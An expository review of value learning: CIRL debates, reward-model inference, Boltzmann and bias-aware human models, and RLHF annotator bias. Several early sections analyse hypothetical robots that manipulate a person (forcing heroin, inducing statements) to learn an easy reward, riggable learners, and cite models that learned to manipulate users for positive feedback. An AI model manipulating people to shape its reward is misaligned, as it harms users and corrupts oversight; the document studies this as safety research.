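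By contrast, a robot that used its own predictions would know that she approves any house whose flaws she can't see, so it would learn nothing from her approval. At even odds that she loves manipulation, a manipulative house would be worth −44.5, and the robot would build one only if it were more than 97% sure that she does.

False assumptions can also stop a capable person from correcting a robot, as happened with the literal robot in the block-building task. The doubling of the odds that limited it is a case of a general rule that Lazarski and Fisac derive. Suppose the person's goal allows k equally good moves, and a rival goal allows m good moves, including all of hers. Even if she never makes a mistake, one move multiplies the odds of her goal against the rival by at most m/k, so if the two goals have the same good moves, the robot can't learn from her move which goal she has. Lazarski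 and Fisac call a robot incorrigible in the short term if she can't correct it in this way.

These cases are a good argument against using the ideal human's policy to describe a real owner. They are a weaker argument against CIRL itself, because the game's definition also allows a robot to respond to whatever policy the owner actually follows.

### Would the assistant set out to manipulate her?

The house-building robot misreads the owner's approval. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made a stronger claim in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), that a CIRL robot would deliberately manipulate a person so that it learned a convenient reward function. He argued that underspecified human models make this possible. If the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational, and it can predict and influence what she does, it could force her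 to confirm, by word or action, that her reward function is one that happens to be easy to maximise. Armstrong thought that giving the robot many human models wouldn't help, because it would manipulate the choice among them in the same way.

Several people disagreed in the comments, including jessicata, who pointed out that CIRL treats the person's reward function as a historical fact, which the robot can discover but not change. In jessicata's example, a robot is deciding whether to give a woman heroin, and it starts with a 40% probability that she likes it. Heroin is worth +5 to her if she does and −5 if she doesn't, and going without is worth 0. Whether or not she receives any, she then says whether she likes heroin, and in the robot's model her report is correct 80% of the time.

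Giving her heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the robot refuses. It also has no reason to give her heroin as an experiment, because it expects her answer to be equally informative without it.

jessicata then tried to reconstruct a robot that would behave as Armstrong feared. This robot needs two models of the person. Model P predicts what she will say after each action the robot could take. Model Q infers her reward function from what she says. The robot scores each action like this:

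score(a) = Σ P(y | a) × V(a, y)

Here a is the robot's action, y is one of her possible answers, and the sum is over all her possible answers. V(a, y) is the value of a under the belief that Q produces after answer y.

Suppose that P correctly predicts that anyone on heroin will say she likes it, while reports are still 80% reliable under Q. The robot therefore expects a "yes", which under Q raises the probability that she likes heroin from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.727. The expected score for giving it is then 0.727 × 5 − 0.273 × 5 ≈ 2.27. Refusing scores 0, so the robot gives her heroin to get an answer it already predicts. With these numbers, it will do so whenever P assigns a probability above 61% to a "yes".

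| How the robot models her | Chance it gives to a "yes" after heroin | Value of giving heroin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model: her reports are 80% reliable | 44% | −1 | Refuse |
| Two models: P predicts a "yes", Q treats reports as 80% reliable | 100% | +2.27 | Give |
| One model: anyone on heroin says "yes" | 100% | −1 | Refuse |

The robot in the last row makes the same prediction as the one above it, but it also knows that she would give the same answer whatever she really wanted, so it learns nothing from a "yes". The robot in the second row does harm because it predicts her answer accurately but ignores that prediction when it infers what she wants. If the house-building robot did the same, it would do worse than in the original example. It would predict approval, treat approval as proof that she loves manipulation, and score the manipulative house at 11 against 8 for the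 open one. It would then build the manipulative house in the first round, however unlikely it initially thought it was that she loves manipulation.

### Does anyone build such a robot?

jessicata replied that the two-model robot was inconsistent with the work on IRL and CIRL, and that nobody, as far as jessicata knew, had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. Another commenter, paulfchristiano, made a more general argument. Designers normally use a single model in which a person's preferences are a hidden cause of what she says and does. If those preferences are fixed before the robot's first action, the robot can't expect any action to shift its belief in a particular direction. In the first row of the table, it expects to end up at 0.727 with probability 0.44 and at 0.143 with probability 0.56, and the average is 0.4, where it started.

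The argument also applies to a robot with a false model. Suppose the robot believes people's statements about their preferences are always true, and it could easily make someone say she wants to die. If it doesn't know that its action would affect what she says, it has no reason to take that action to get the statement. If it does know, it won't treat the statement as evidence of what she wanted. paulfchristiano concluded that no Bayesian agent with fixed values would manipulate people in the way Armstrong described.

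The critics are right that, in the heroin example, the robot gains from manipulation only if it predicts the human's behaviour with one model and infers her preferences with another. But even if, as they claim, nobody proposes such a robot, designers could build one by accident. paulfchristiano accepted that the problem could arise if designers wrote the rule for interpreting behaviour directly, without modelling what causes the behaviour, or if they let the human's preferences depend on what the robot does.

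Armstrong gave an example of the first mistake. A robot has to find out whether a woman wants a delivery at home or at the office, and its designers define "wants it at home" as "says home when asked". If going to the office takes more energy, the robot benefits from making her say "home". He argued that most proposals for value learning failed to fix the person's values in advance, and that doing so was hard. paulfchristiano agreed that specifying how behaviour depends on preferences is very difficult.

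Engineers do build systems that optimise for what people say. In experiments published in 2025, researchers trained language models to maximise feedback from users, and the models could learn to manipulate users into giving positive feedback. The models were not inferring anyone's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about CIRL, but it does show that the mistake in the delivery example is realistic.

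A robot with fixed values and a single model can still do harm unintentionally. If someone else gives the woman heroin and she says she likes it, the robot in the first row of the table will raise its estimate to 0.727 and start supplying her with heroin. jessicata accepted that a CIRL robot would draw this conclusion after the fact.

tom4everitt (2017), in *CIRL Wireheading*, described a robot that gets stuck in a similar way. Wireheading usually means that a machine takes over its own reward signal. In this example, a robot can go to either of two states or let its supervisor decide. The supervisor prefers the first state. In the second, the robot's sensors are faulty, so when the supervisor tries to return to the first, the robot records the opposite choice. It concludes that the supervisor prefers the second state and stays there. Nothing the supervisor does in the first state can correct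 this belief, because the supervisor has no action that leads from there to the second.

Armstrong commented that a person who acts irrationally would make a better example than a faulty sensor. tom4everitt agreed that drugs or propaganda could be modelled similarly. A robot could partly protect itself by trusting its estimate of a state only when several sources support that estimate, but this fails if a whole cluster of states gives consistent false evidence.

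### A person who likes heroin only when forced

Armstrong rejected the two-model reconstruction. He had in mind a robot that assumes the person always acts optimally and still predicts her behaviour accurately, because it can choose a reward function complicated enough to fit whatever she does. If she seeks more heroin after the robot forces it on her, and avoids it otherwise, the robot may infer that she likes heroin when it is forced on her. Likewise, if someone points a gun at her and tells her to say that she is perfectly happy, the robot concludes that she enjoys being threatened.

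A follow-up post, *Heroin model*, gives a numerical example. The robot can force heroin on a person or leave her alone. She can then respond in five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. She strongly seeks it if the robot forced it on her and mildly avoids it otherwise. Her possible reward functions include simple ones, such as a strong or mild dislike of heroin, and compound ones that depend on whether the robot forced it on her. The robot assumes that she acts rationally given her reward function.

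At first the robot assigns a probability of 0.45 to her strongly disliking heroin and 0.45 to her mildly disliking it. Forcing heroin on her is worth −2 if the dislike is strong and −1 if it is mild, while leaving her alone is worth 2 or 1. Even if the remaining 10% goes to a strong liking, forcing has an expected value of −1.15 and leaving her alone has one of 1.15, so the robot leaves her alone.

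Then the robot learns exactly how people respond to heroin. The only one of its reward functions that fits is the one in which she strongly likes heroin if forced and mildly dislikes it otherwise. Forcing is worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1, so the robot forces heroin on her. It has used a single model, predicted her behaviour correctly, and treated her reward function as fixed throughout. *Heroin model* attributes the error to the assumption that she is rational, since the drug overrides what she originally wanted. Learning more about her behaviour can't reveal this error, because a complicated enough reward function can make any behaviour look rational.

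One reply to the post pointed out that the person never chooses whether the robot forces heroin on her, so her behaviour can't show whether she is better off with force or without it. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after the robot forces heroin on her leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. In the example, subtracting only 2 makes forcing worth 0, which is less than the 1 for leaving her alone. So the robot's choice depends on its prior.

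The original calculation implicitly treats how strongly she seeks heroin as a measure of her well-being. The commenter asked why her seeking shouldn't mean that going without had become terrible, and the reply acknowledged that this was a good point. Another commenter described a drug whose only effect is to relieve its own very unpleasant withdrawal symptoms. A rational person would avoid the first dose and seek every later one, as the person in *Heroin model* does, and forcing the first dose on that rational person would plainly harm her.

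The commenter who found the gap suggested looking at whether she tries to cause or prevent the event that her reward function depends on. If she fights off the needle, a robot that thinks she is rational has to conclude that she is worse off with force. If she does nothing either way, it should treat the two situations as equally good. This would fix the example, but only if she can see the event coming and can influence it.

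The objection refutes the claim that such a robot will predictably manipulate people into preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong is still right that a fixed reward function and accurate predictions don't guarantee good behaviour. His critic's version of the robot behaves well under one prior and badly under another, and its designers can't learn which prior to use from any record of what the human does after the robot has acted.

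### When can a learner steer what it learns?

The 2016 dispute was partly about which conditions a learning process must meet to be safe from manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two such conditions. A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change the reward function it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not alter. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

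In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A banking career is worth 10 if the child has learned to want it, and a medical career is worth 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
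|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the last row, the child asks the mother in order to get the easier goal and learns nothing. The two-model heroin robot is riggable in the same way, because giving the person heroin reliably raises its estimate of how likely they are to like it. In the middle row, the child can't change the odds of either goal, but if the parents disagree, the answer still depends on which one the child asks, so no fact about the world determines the child's goal.

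In one chess example, a coin flip decides whether a machine plays white or black, and the machine is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win or for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The machine still chooses to be rewarded for the other side's win, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

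This supports Armstrong's 2016 point that it isn't enough for a robot's expected belief to stay the same whatever it does. It also supports paulfchristiano's requirement that the person's values be fixed before the robot acts, which rules out the chess machine as well. Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable learner may accept a sure loss on every reward function it is considering in order to push its learning in one direction. They propose a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

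The robot in *Heroin model* already meets the stricter condition of being uninfluenceable. The reward function it computes for the person depends only on how she would respond with and without force, which is fixed before the robot acts. The robot still forces heroin on her, because being uninfluenceable stops it from steering what it learns but doesn't ensure that it interprets her behaviour correctly.

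## What do models of random error add, and what do they miss?

The usual way to allow for human error is to assume that a person aims for the best option and sometimes misses at random. In the Boltzmann model, small misses are common and large ones are rare. Written out in full, the probability that she takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to her, so that the probabilities add up to one. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir wrote α instead of β and described it as the observer's confidence that the expert picks good actions. Strictly, they noted, the observer should be uncertain about this number too, but they fixed it to keep the calculation simple.

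Another version applies to whole trajectories:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total discounted reward of the trajectory)

Ziebart and colleagues reached an exponential formula of this kind in 2008 from a different starting point. They described each journey by its features, such as road type and number of hard left turns, and averaged these over the observed journeys. They then chose the probability distribution over routes that reproduces those averages with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this the most non-committal choice, because it matches the averages and assumes nothing else. Their formula has no separate β, since larger weights on the features have the same effect as a larger β.

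Lecture slides from the University of Toronto reproduce the results of their test on drivers' routes. The trajectory model's predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 77.3% for the single-choice model of Ramachandran and Amir and 72.4% for a rule that minimised expected travel time. The two models' scores were much closer to each other than to the score of the travel-time rule, which learned nothing from the drivers.

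Both are still in use. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists them beside a model in which the person acts rationally except for rare lapses. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the single-choice formula with one β for everything the person does.

### What a frequency reveals

Suppose a commuter can take a bus worth 1 to her or a tram worth 0. At β = 0 she picks at random. At β = 1 she takes the bus with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and at β = 3 she takes it 95% of the time.

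The Boltzmann model allows for occasional mistakes, and it also lets the observer learn how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A Boltzmann commuter takes the bus more often the more she prefers it, whereas an optimal commuter takes it every day even if it is only slightly better.

The value of β also sets how strongly each choice counts as evidence. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between "the bus is better by 1" and "the tram is better by 1", then sees her take the bus on seven days out of ten. The odds for the bus rise to about 55 to 1 if β is 1, and to about 163,000 to 1 if β is 3.

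If she takes the bus on 73% of days, the formula implies that β times the gap in value is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The gap could be 1 with β = 1, 10 with β = 0.1, or 0.1 with β = 10. All three combinations predict the same frequencies, so we can infer only the product of β and the gap from her choices, however many days we observe.

This ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect which policy is best, so an assistant that only has to pick her transport can fix β at any positive number. The ambiguity matters when the assistant has to compare people. If her neighbour takes the bus 95% of the time, the neighbour may care three times as much about the bus or may be three times as consistent. An assistant with one bus ticket to give away needs to know which, and a designer who sets β to 1 for both people has assumed that the neighbour cares more.

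A known reward would set the scale. If the observer knows that a pound is worth 1 to her and sees how reliably she picks the cheaper of two identical tickets, it can calculate β and apply it to her choice between the bus and the tram. But this works only if she is equally careful about both choices.

The single-choice formula also leaves out her attitude to risk. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that its observer can learn only about the average reward from demonstrations, because Q* depends on nothing else. A route worth 5 every day and a route worth 0 or 10 with equal chance have the same Q*. A commuter who hates uncertainty will avoid the second, and the observer will conclude that it is worth less than 5 on average.

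### Two routes and a copy

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with probability proportional to its desirability. The Boltzmann model is a special case in which desirability is the exponential of reward. Critics, including Gérard Debreu in 1960, soon noticed that the rule predicts choices poorly when some options are near-copies of others.

Say a woman can walk to work over a bridge or through a park, and both routes are equally good. The trajectory formula gives each a probability of one half. The council then opens another path through the park, a few metres from the old one and just as quick. The formula now gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so the chance that she walks through the park rises to two thirds, although the park hasn't become any more attractive.

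If she first decides between bridge and park, and picks a path only once she is inside the park, each step is an even choice and the single-choice formula still gives the park 50%. But if all three paths start from the same junction, this formula also gives 67%. The prediction depends on how the designer divides the walk into choices.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this is a serious problem in robotics. A robot arm can move a cup along infinitely many slightly different paths, and some regions contain far more of them than others. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, including itself:

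P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward) / total similarity

With two identical park paths, the bridge has a total similarity of 1 and each park path has 2. The weights are 1, ½ and ½, so the bridge keeps its 50%. If the park paths are only half similar, each has a total of 1.5 and the bridge gets 43%. Bobu and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the trajectories' features, and they automatically choose how quickly similarity falls off with distance.

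They tested the prediction on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 chose between the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, LESS predicted 47.5%, and 41% actually did. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. With so few people, this doesn't show that LESS is exactly right, and the true effect of near-copies may lie between the two predictions. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes.

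A robot using the Boltzmann model would also infer the wrong preferences from these choices. In the second group, an average of about 20% of people took each right-hand route, and about twice that share took the left route. The robot would infer a fairly strong preference for going left, even though the first group had slightly preferred the right.

In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the robot inferred rewards better when its model matched the one that generated the demonstrations. If people behave as LESS describes, a robot that uses the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, where many similar trajectories would have done as well, and too much from one in a sparse region.

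Bobu and colleagues then had twelve people guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A robot can't consider every possible trajectory, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of them. In a task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model from one sample to the next when the samples were small, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more trajectories. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. These tests couldn't measure accuracy, since nobody knew the participants' true rewards. LESS also needs a designer to specify which features make two trajectories similar, and people may group trajectories differently.

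### The same mistake every day

Independent errors tend to cancel out, so an observer with a long enough record can infer what the person was aiming for. Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel out, and an observer who believes all errors are random will mistake them for preferences.

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing is tedious and lowers her utility by 1, finishing brings her an unknown reward, and each day of delay lowers her utility slightly more. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until the last day.

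Steinhardt and Evans compared two Bayesian observers of Alice, who didn't write a paper until the ninth day. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After six days it was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she wrote it, the observer's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now explained everything she had done as noise. The second observer also considered that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, who gives too much weight to immediate costs and rewards. It never became confident that she didn't care.

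A rough calculation shows why the first observer fails. If Alice wanted to write the paper and had an independent 10% chance of slipping each day, she would slip eight times in a row about once in 100 million attempts. If she tossed a coin each day, she would produce the same record once in 512. The observer therefore favors the coin-toss explanation, under which her actions give no information about what she wants.

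The same kind of mistake can arise if the observer is wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting his password may appear to enjoy resetting it if the observer assumes he remembers it. An observer who is wrong about what a person can do may also conclude that she wanted to avoid something that was never possible for her. Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions. If a pilot hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, labeling this a chosen action assumes that it reflects his values.

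Long-term plans create a further difficulty. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes she likes boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her plan could be right every time, but a few small errors about the details would bring its accuracy below 99%. Designers who choose the model that predicts best may therefore choose the one with the wrong reward, which also predicts that she would ignore a shortcut to her goal. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the correct model to predict the details better, since people working towards a goal do boring tasks in a recognisably different way. But they point out that simple statistical models of word order had often predicted text better than models that included grammatical structure.

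Much of the available data also covers many people for only a short time each, which makes their plans harder to infer. Two people who act differently on the same day may have different goals or may be at different stages of the same plan. Websites can collect data on one person for years, but the data may include her reading course notes and not her taking the exam.

Better data could in principle reduce these problems, but Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case where it doesn't help. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations. People who doubt this theory rely on what they know about addiction, which a model of random error doesn't include.

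### Treating a habit as one choice

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) deals with repeated errors while keeping most of the Boltzmann model. Its example is a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the best, but she has taken A four days in a row. The trajectory model uses her past actions only to update the observer's beliefs about her reward function. If the observer already knows that function, the model still predicts B for the fifth day, because it treats each day as an independent draw.

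Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person makes one noisy choice among whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected return of the policy)

Better policies are more likely, but once a person has a policy, she keeps following it, including its mistakes. The observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it as the person acts.

In a simplified version with two routes, suppose that 80% of people habitually take the better route, B, 20% habitually take A, and everyone follows their habit on 90% of days. On the first day, the chance that a person takes A is 26%. After she has taken it four times, the observer is almost certain that A is her habit and gives her a 90% chance of taking it again. Under a model that treats days as independent, the chance would still be 26%.

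The idea is hard to apply to real tasks because there are infinitely many policies. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy, and they reward it for producing policies that are good and varied. They then generate thousands of simulated runs and train another network on them to predict a person's next action from their earlier ones.

The first test of the policy distribution used simulated people who carried apples around an obstacle and had a usual direction for each leg of the trip. Some followed it every time and others only half the time. The policy distribution predicted all of them better than the Boltzmann model did, and its advantage was largest for the most consistent people.

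The harder test used recordings of real people playing in three kitchens in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of other people playing in the same kitchen, although it needed no human data beforehand and each game lasted less than three minutes.

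Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners with each model, and those trained with the policy distribution worked better with a simulated human than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so the benefit may have come more from training with a wider range of people than from adapting to a particular person.

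The reward was known in all of these experiments. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a model that predicts people better will also infer their rewards better, but leave testing this to future work. Milli and Dragan's results on teaching are a reason for caution, because a model that predicted people better was worse at inferring their rewards.

The two-route example suggests how reward inference would change. Suppose the observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer A or B. If each day is an independent draw, the odds that she prefers A are about 66 to 1 after four days of A, and they keep growing with each further day of A. If she chose a habit once, the odds are 4 to 1 and never go any higher, because further days only confirm that she has the habit. This keeps the observer from becoming too confident when she makes the same mistake every day, but it also means the observer learns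 little about what she wants from years of watching one routine.

### Letting β vary

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) keeps the original formula but replaces the constant β with a function of the state, β(s). The model can then represent a commuter who is careful on her usual line but erratic in an unfamiliar station.

For any positive β, the better of two options is the more likely choice, so changing β from state to state can make a person more or less reliable but can't give her a consistent tendency to choose the worse option. The woman in the earlier example prefers oranges but always picks up the apple at the front of the bowl. Even at β = 0, where choices are random, the probability of a hundred apples in a row is about one in 10³⁰. An observer who considers every positive β will still conclude that she prefers apples.

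In 2026, researchers applied a varying β to language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to get high scores. The usual formula for a comparison is the Boltzmann model with two options, and β is normally the same for all annotators and questions.

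Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. One of their examples is a well-known question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues ask another language model to estimate the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias of this kind, and then set

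β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

That experiment used about 29,000 test cases for 29 cognitive biases. The researchers turned each case into a pair of answers, one unbiased and one biased, and simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased one. They then trained a small language model on these preferences and counted how often it gave the unbiased answer. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

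| Biased preferences for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased preferences for each unbiased one, Horter and colleagues also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and random values, and all did about as badly as β = 1. Changing a fixed β doesn't help because it only rescales the reward gap. When three quarters of the annotators prefer the biased answer, the formula fits β times the gap at ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of that answer. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 therefore raises the gap from 1.1 to 11, and the biased answer still scores higher. If each question is taken on its own, the unbiased answer scores higher when the comparisons favouring it have more than three times the β of those favouring the biased answer.

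The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the trained model improved on a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because without them it got some biases systematically backwards. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, rating only how misleading the question was, and ignoring which answer the annotator chose, gave no improvement over a fixed β.

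The main comparison used no human annotators, and every question had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model decides which human preferences to discount. Logic determines the correct answer to the Linda problem, but there is no comparable standard for deciding whether Bob should want to smoke.

Because β depends on the answer the annotator chose, the formula no longer gives valid probabilities for her choices. Suppose the unbiased answer is better by 2, and β is 0.95 if the annotator picks it and 0.05 if she picks the other. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 87% and 47.5%, which add up to more than 100%. It can weight evidence, but it can't predict what an annotator will do. It also can only discount a biased choice. If an annotator fell for a certain bias every time, reversing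 her choices would always give the right answer, but this method would ignore them.

### Careful about the cup, careless about the laptop

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of a task its own β. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop on the table. If each feature has a weight in her reward and a β for how consistently she attends to it, the probability of a trajectory is

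P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × weightᵢ × featureᵢ)

This version can describe a person who usually chooses the worse option. Suppose a short path scores 1 for speed and 0 for distance from the laptop, and a longer path scores 0 for speed and 1 for distance. Speed has a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 3, so the longer path is better by 2. If her β is 1 for speed and 0 for distance, she takes the short path 73% of the time.

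Giving each feature its own β makes the scale problem worse. With a single β, the observer can't tell how large her rewards are, but it still knows which path she would prefer. With separate βs, it can infer only the product of each feature's β and weight. A product of zero could mean that she doesn't care about the laptop or that she wasn't paying attention to it, and the best path depends on which is true. Merker and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone can't settle this, so their robot asks her.

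The robot first looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If a person always holds the cup upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, she probably wasn't attending to the laptop. The robot uses simulations to estimate how much each feature should vary when a person attends to it and when she doesn't. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it gives that feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones.

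In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and up to five more on request. Asking about the features that the method identified generally worked better than asking about random ones.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the learned rewards' score by an average of 0.021 on a scale normalised by the range of possible results, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

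Most of this gain came from the change in β. When the robot named the feature but treated all demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017. When the researchers applied the new β values in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So an explanation helps mainly because it tells the robot what the person was attending to. Explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred them, five preferred seeing the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

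The researchers told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. So the study didn't test whether the robot can find a neglected feature in real people's demonstrations or tell neglect from indifference.

A separate β for each feature still can't reverse a feature's effect. Suppose the person cares about the laptop and watches it closely, but always misjudges the distance and steers the cup towards it. Any positive β for that feature makes trajectories further from the laptop more likely, other things being equal. The robot will conclude that she wants the cup near the laptop or, if it allows only weights that favour distance, that she wasn't paying attention. To infer her preference correctly, the robot would need a model of how she misjudges distance.

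## What do models of specific biases and limits add?

A person who always steers the cup towards the laptop because she misjudges distance is making a particular mistake, and a designer can write that mistake down. The usual method is to express the bias as a formula with a number for its strength, build the formula into the human model, and have the observer estimate the strength together with the reward:

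P(reward, bias | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, bias) × P(reward) × P(bias)

An observer that models only random error has to attribute an odd choice to preference or noise, but one that models a specific bias can also treat the choice as evidence of that bias.

### Lunch with a tempted planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this method to false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they count as $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she switches and takes the $100. The discount factor γ of an ordinary MDP never causes this reversal,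 because each extra day of waiting shrinks every reward in the same proportion.

A person who plans several steps ahead must also predict her own later choices. Evans and colleagues model two kinds of planner, both of which choose with Boltzmann noise. A Naive planner assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now. A Sophisticated planner knows that her future self will measure delays from that later point in time.

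In their example, another Alice is looking for lunch, and her walk goes wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a vegetarian café is worth 20 to her and a doughnut 10, that k = 1, and that there is no noise. The café is nine steps away. One doughnut shop, D1, is five steps away in another direction. An identical shop, D2, is beside the route to the café, so after five steps toward the café she will be one step from D2 and four from the café.

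1. At the start, the café counts as 20/10 = 2, D1 as 10/6 = 1.67 and D2 as 10/7 = 1.43. Alice sets off for the café.
2. She is Naive, so she expects to walk past D2.
3. Beside D2, the doughnut counts as 10/2 = 5 and the café as 20/5 = 4. She goes in and has a doughnut.

Her walk makes little sense for a rational person with fixed preferences, who would have gone to D1 if she wanted a doughnut or kept walking if she wanted the café.

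Beth has the same tastes and the same impatience but is Sophisticated. She foresees that the short route ends at D2, which is worth only 1.43 to her now. If a ten-step route to the café avoids D2, the café by that route is worth 20/11 = 1.82 to her now, more than D1, so she takes it. Without that route she would go to D1. If the café were worth more than 25 to her, she would correctly predict that she could resist the doughnut and would take the short route.

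An observer can also reason in reverse, from Alice's walk to her tastes. If Alice is Naive with k = 1, the café must be worth between 16.7 and 25 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to D1, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past D2. With k = 0.1 the range shrinks to between 12.67 and 12.73, and with k = 0 no value fits. So a single walk is evidence about both her tastes and her impatience. Evans and colleagues' algorithm starts with uniform priors and weighs every combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience, planning type and noise on a grid. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive and likes the café somewhat more than doughnuts.

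Beth's beliefs could be another explanation for her choice. Her longer route also leads towards a noodle shop, which is closed. If she thought it was open, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The algorithm therefore gives noodles a high value only in the cases where she believed the shop was open.

In another test, a walker goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes Beth's long route to the café once. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, the algorithm infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise.

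### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier walks that suggested she liked the café, and rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Another 71 people saw a walk with no background and wrote their own explanations, most of which matched something in the model. One explanation was that the walker didn't know about the closer doughnut shop. The judges and the algorithm agreed on the three best kinds of explanation for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

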